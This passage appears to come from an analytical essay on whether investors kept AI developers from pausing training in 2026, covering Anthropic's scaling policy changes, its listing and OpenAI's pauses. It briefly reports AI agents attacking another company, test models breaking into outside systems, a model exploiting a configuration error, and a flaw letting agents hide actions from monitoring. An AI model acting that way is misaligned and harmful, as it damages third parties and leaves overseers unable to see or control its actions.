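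Investors seem more likely to doubt that long pauses will happen than to tolerate them, but this is a judgment about a price that many things affect. Anthropic hasn't announced a major pause since it listed. If it does, the change in its share price over the following days will be much better evidence.

### Whether investors used their power

Investors mostly lack the formal right to stop a pause, contrary to the second premise. They can't outvote the founders and the trust at Anthropic, the nonprofit parent at OpenAI, or Zuckerberg at Meta. But they can withhold money or encourage staff to leave, as OpenAI's investors showed when they helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023.

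Refusing money would have hurt OpenAI most. It lost $39 billion in 2025, so $30 billion would cover about nine months of losses at that rate. A group of large investors could have told OpenAI in late September that they would invest only if it resumed training, but there is no evidence that anyone did. SoftBank paid its last $10 billion instalment in October, after both training pauses, but it had agreed to the payment months earlier.

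The same threat would have little effect on Anthropic now, because its listing left it with $237.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. Investors had more bargaining power before the listing, and they used it to argue for a lower price.

No public evidence supports the third premise, that investors use their power to stop pauses. By early December, no shareholder letter or lawsuit, board resignation or reported quarrel among investors over any of the 2026 pauses had become public. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, but that was before the summer's pauses, and the trust had chosen him as a director.

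The plaintiffs in the known lawsuits want more caution. Moran reported that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. If courts take such cases seriously, investors will have a financial reason to want documented pauses.

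The lack of a public dispute is only moderate evidence that there was no private one. Most news stories about the pauses dealt with security failures and didn't discuss shareholders. A large investor can also call the chief executive, which is quicker than writing a public letter and less likely to lower the value of its shares.

The public mostly hears about pauses that happened. If an investor persuaded a developer in June not to pause, there would be no announcement to include in the table. The events of 2026 disprove the claim that investor pressure always prevents pauses, but they don't show how many pauses it prevented or whether it shortened others.

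### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability with safety measures. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, and to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Anyone who invested after that had been warned that the company might stop training and would need money in reserve.

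The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

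In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the new policy, if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

If a new model passed a danger threshold in March and the safeguards weren't ready until September, Anthropic's 2023 policy would require it to stop for six months whatever its rivals did, but its 2026 policy would let it continue if OpenAI were only a month behind. The leading developers compete closely, so Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead to trigger a pause.

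Anthropic weakened its promise to pause as it was becoming better able to afford a pause. It could now easily afford to stop for six months or a year, which seems to be the kind of pause its 2023 policy was written for. Stopping for several years would be harder, because it owes more than $450 billion for computing by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change. Anthropic expected to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares, so it had a reason to drop a promise that might frighten buyers, but its stated argument about competitors would apply even if it had no outside investors.

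### Competition, investors and other explanations

Competition and investor pressure are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. Investors dislike a pause largely because rivals may take customers, and a developer that loses customers will find it harder to raise money. But the two pressures should sometimes lead to different behaviour. A developer worried mainly about rivals should be willing to pause if they pause too, while one whose investors need cash by a certain date should resist even a joint pause.

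Anthropic's conduct fits the first pattern better. Its February policy made pausing depend on competitors. In September, two months before the company listed, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, even though alarming investors then could have cost the company money. Altman also blamed competition, warning on the day Anthropic set its offer price that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

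The best evidence for investor pressure is the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which was about to list, said in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models. OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing on September 13, and within about two weeks it began its broadest pause and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Managers preparing to sell shares may avoid a pause without anyone asking them to, in which case there would be no letter or lawsuit as evidence of that pressure.

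But the difference in the two companies' security problems probably explains more than the difference in their listing plans. OpenAI announced its August pause while it was still expected to list, and it was asking private investors for $30 billion during its September pause. It also had more to fix than Anthropic, because its agents had carried out a large attack on another company. Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, but that happened because Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake.

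Staff may have influenced OpenAI's decision more than outside investors did. Several senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left the company, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Many of those researchers own OpenAI shares, so some of the pressure to pause came from shareholders. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning about AI. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which meant giving up money.

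The type of fault also helps explain how long the pauses lasted. OpenAI stopped in September because a model had exploited a configuration error, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company restarted after finding and fixing further weaknesses. Engineers can sometimes repair such faults in 11 days. Showing that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive people could take far longer, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

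OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October. A developer that sets its own conditions for ending a pause can shorten it because of pressure from investors, pressure from customers or its own ambitions, and outsiders would have trouble telling which of these was the reason.
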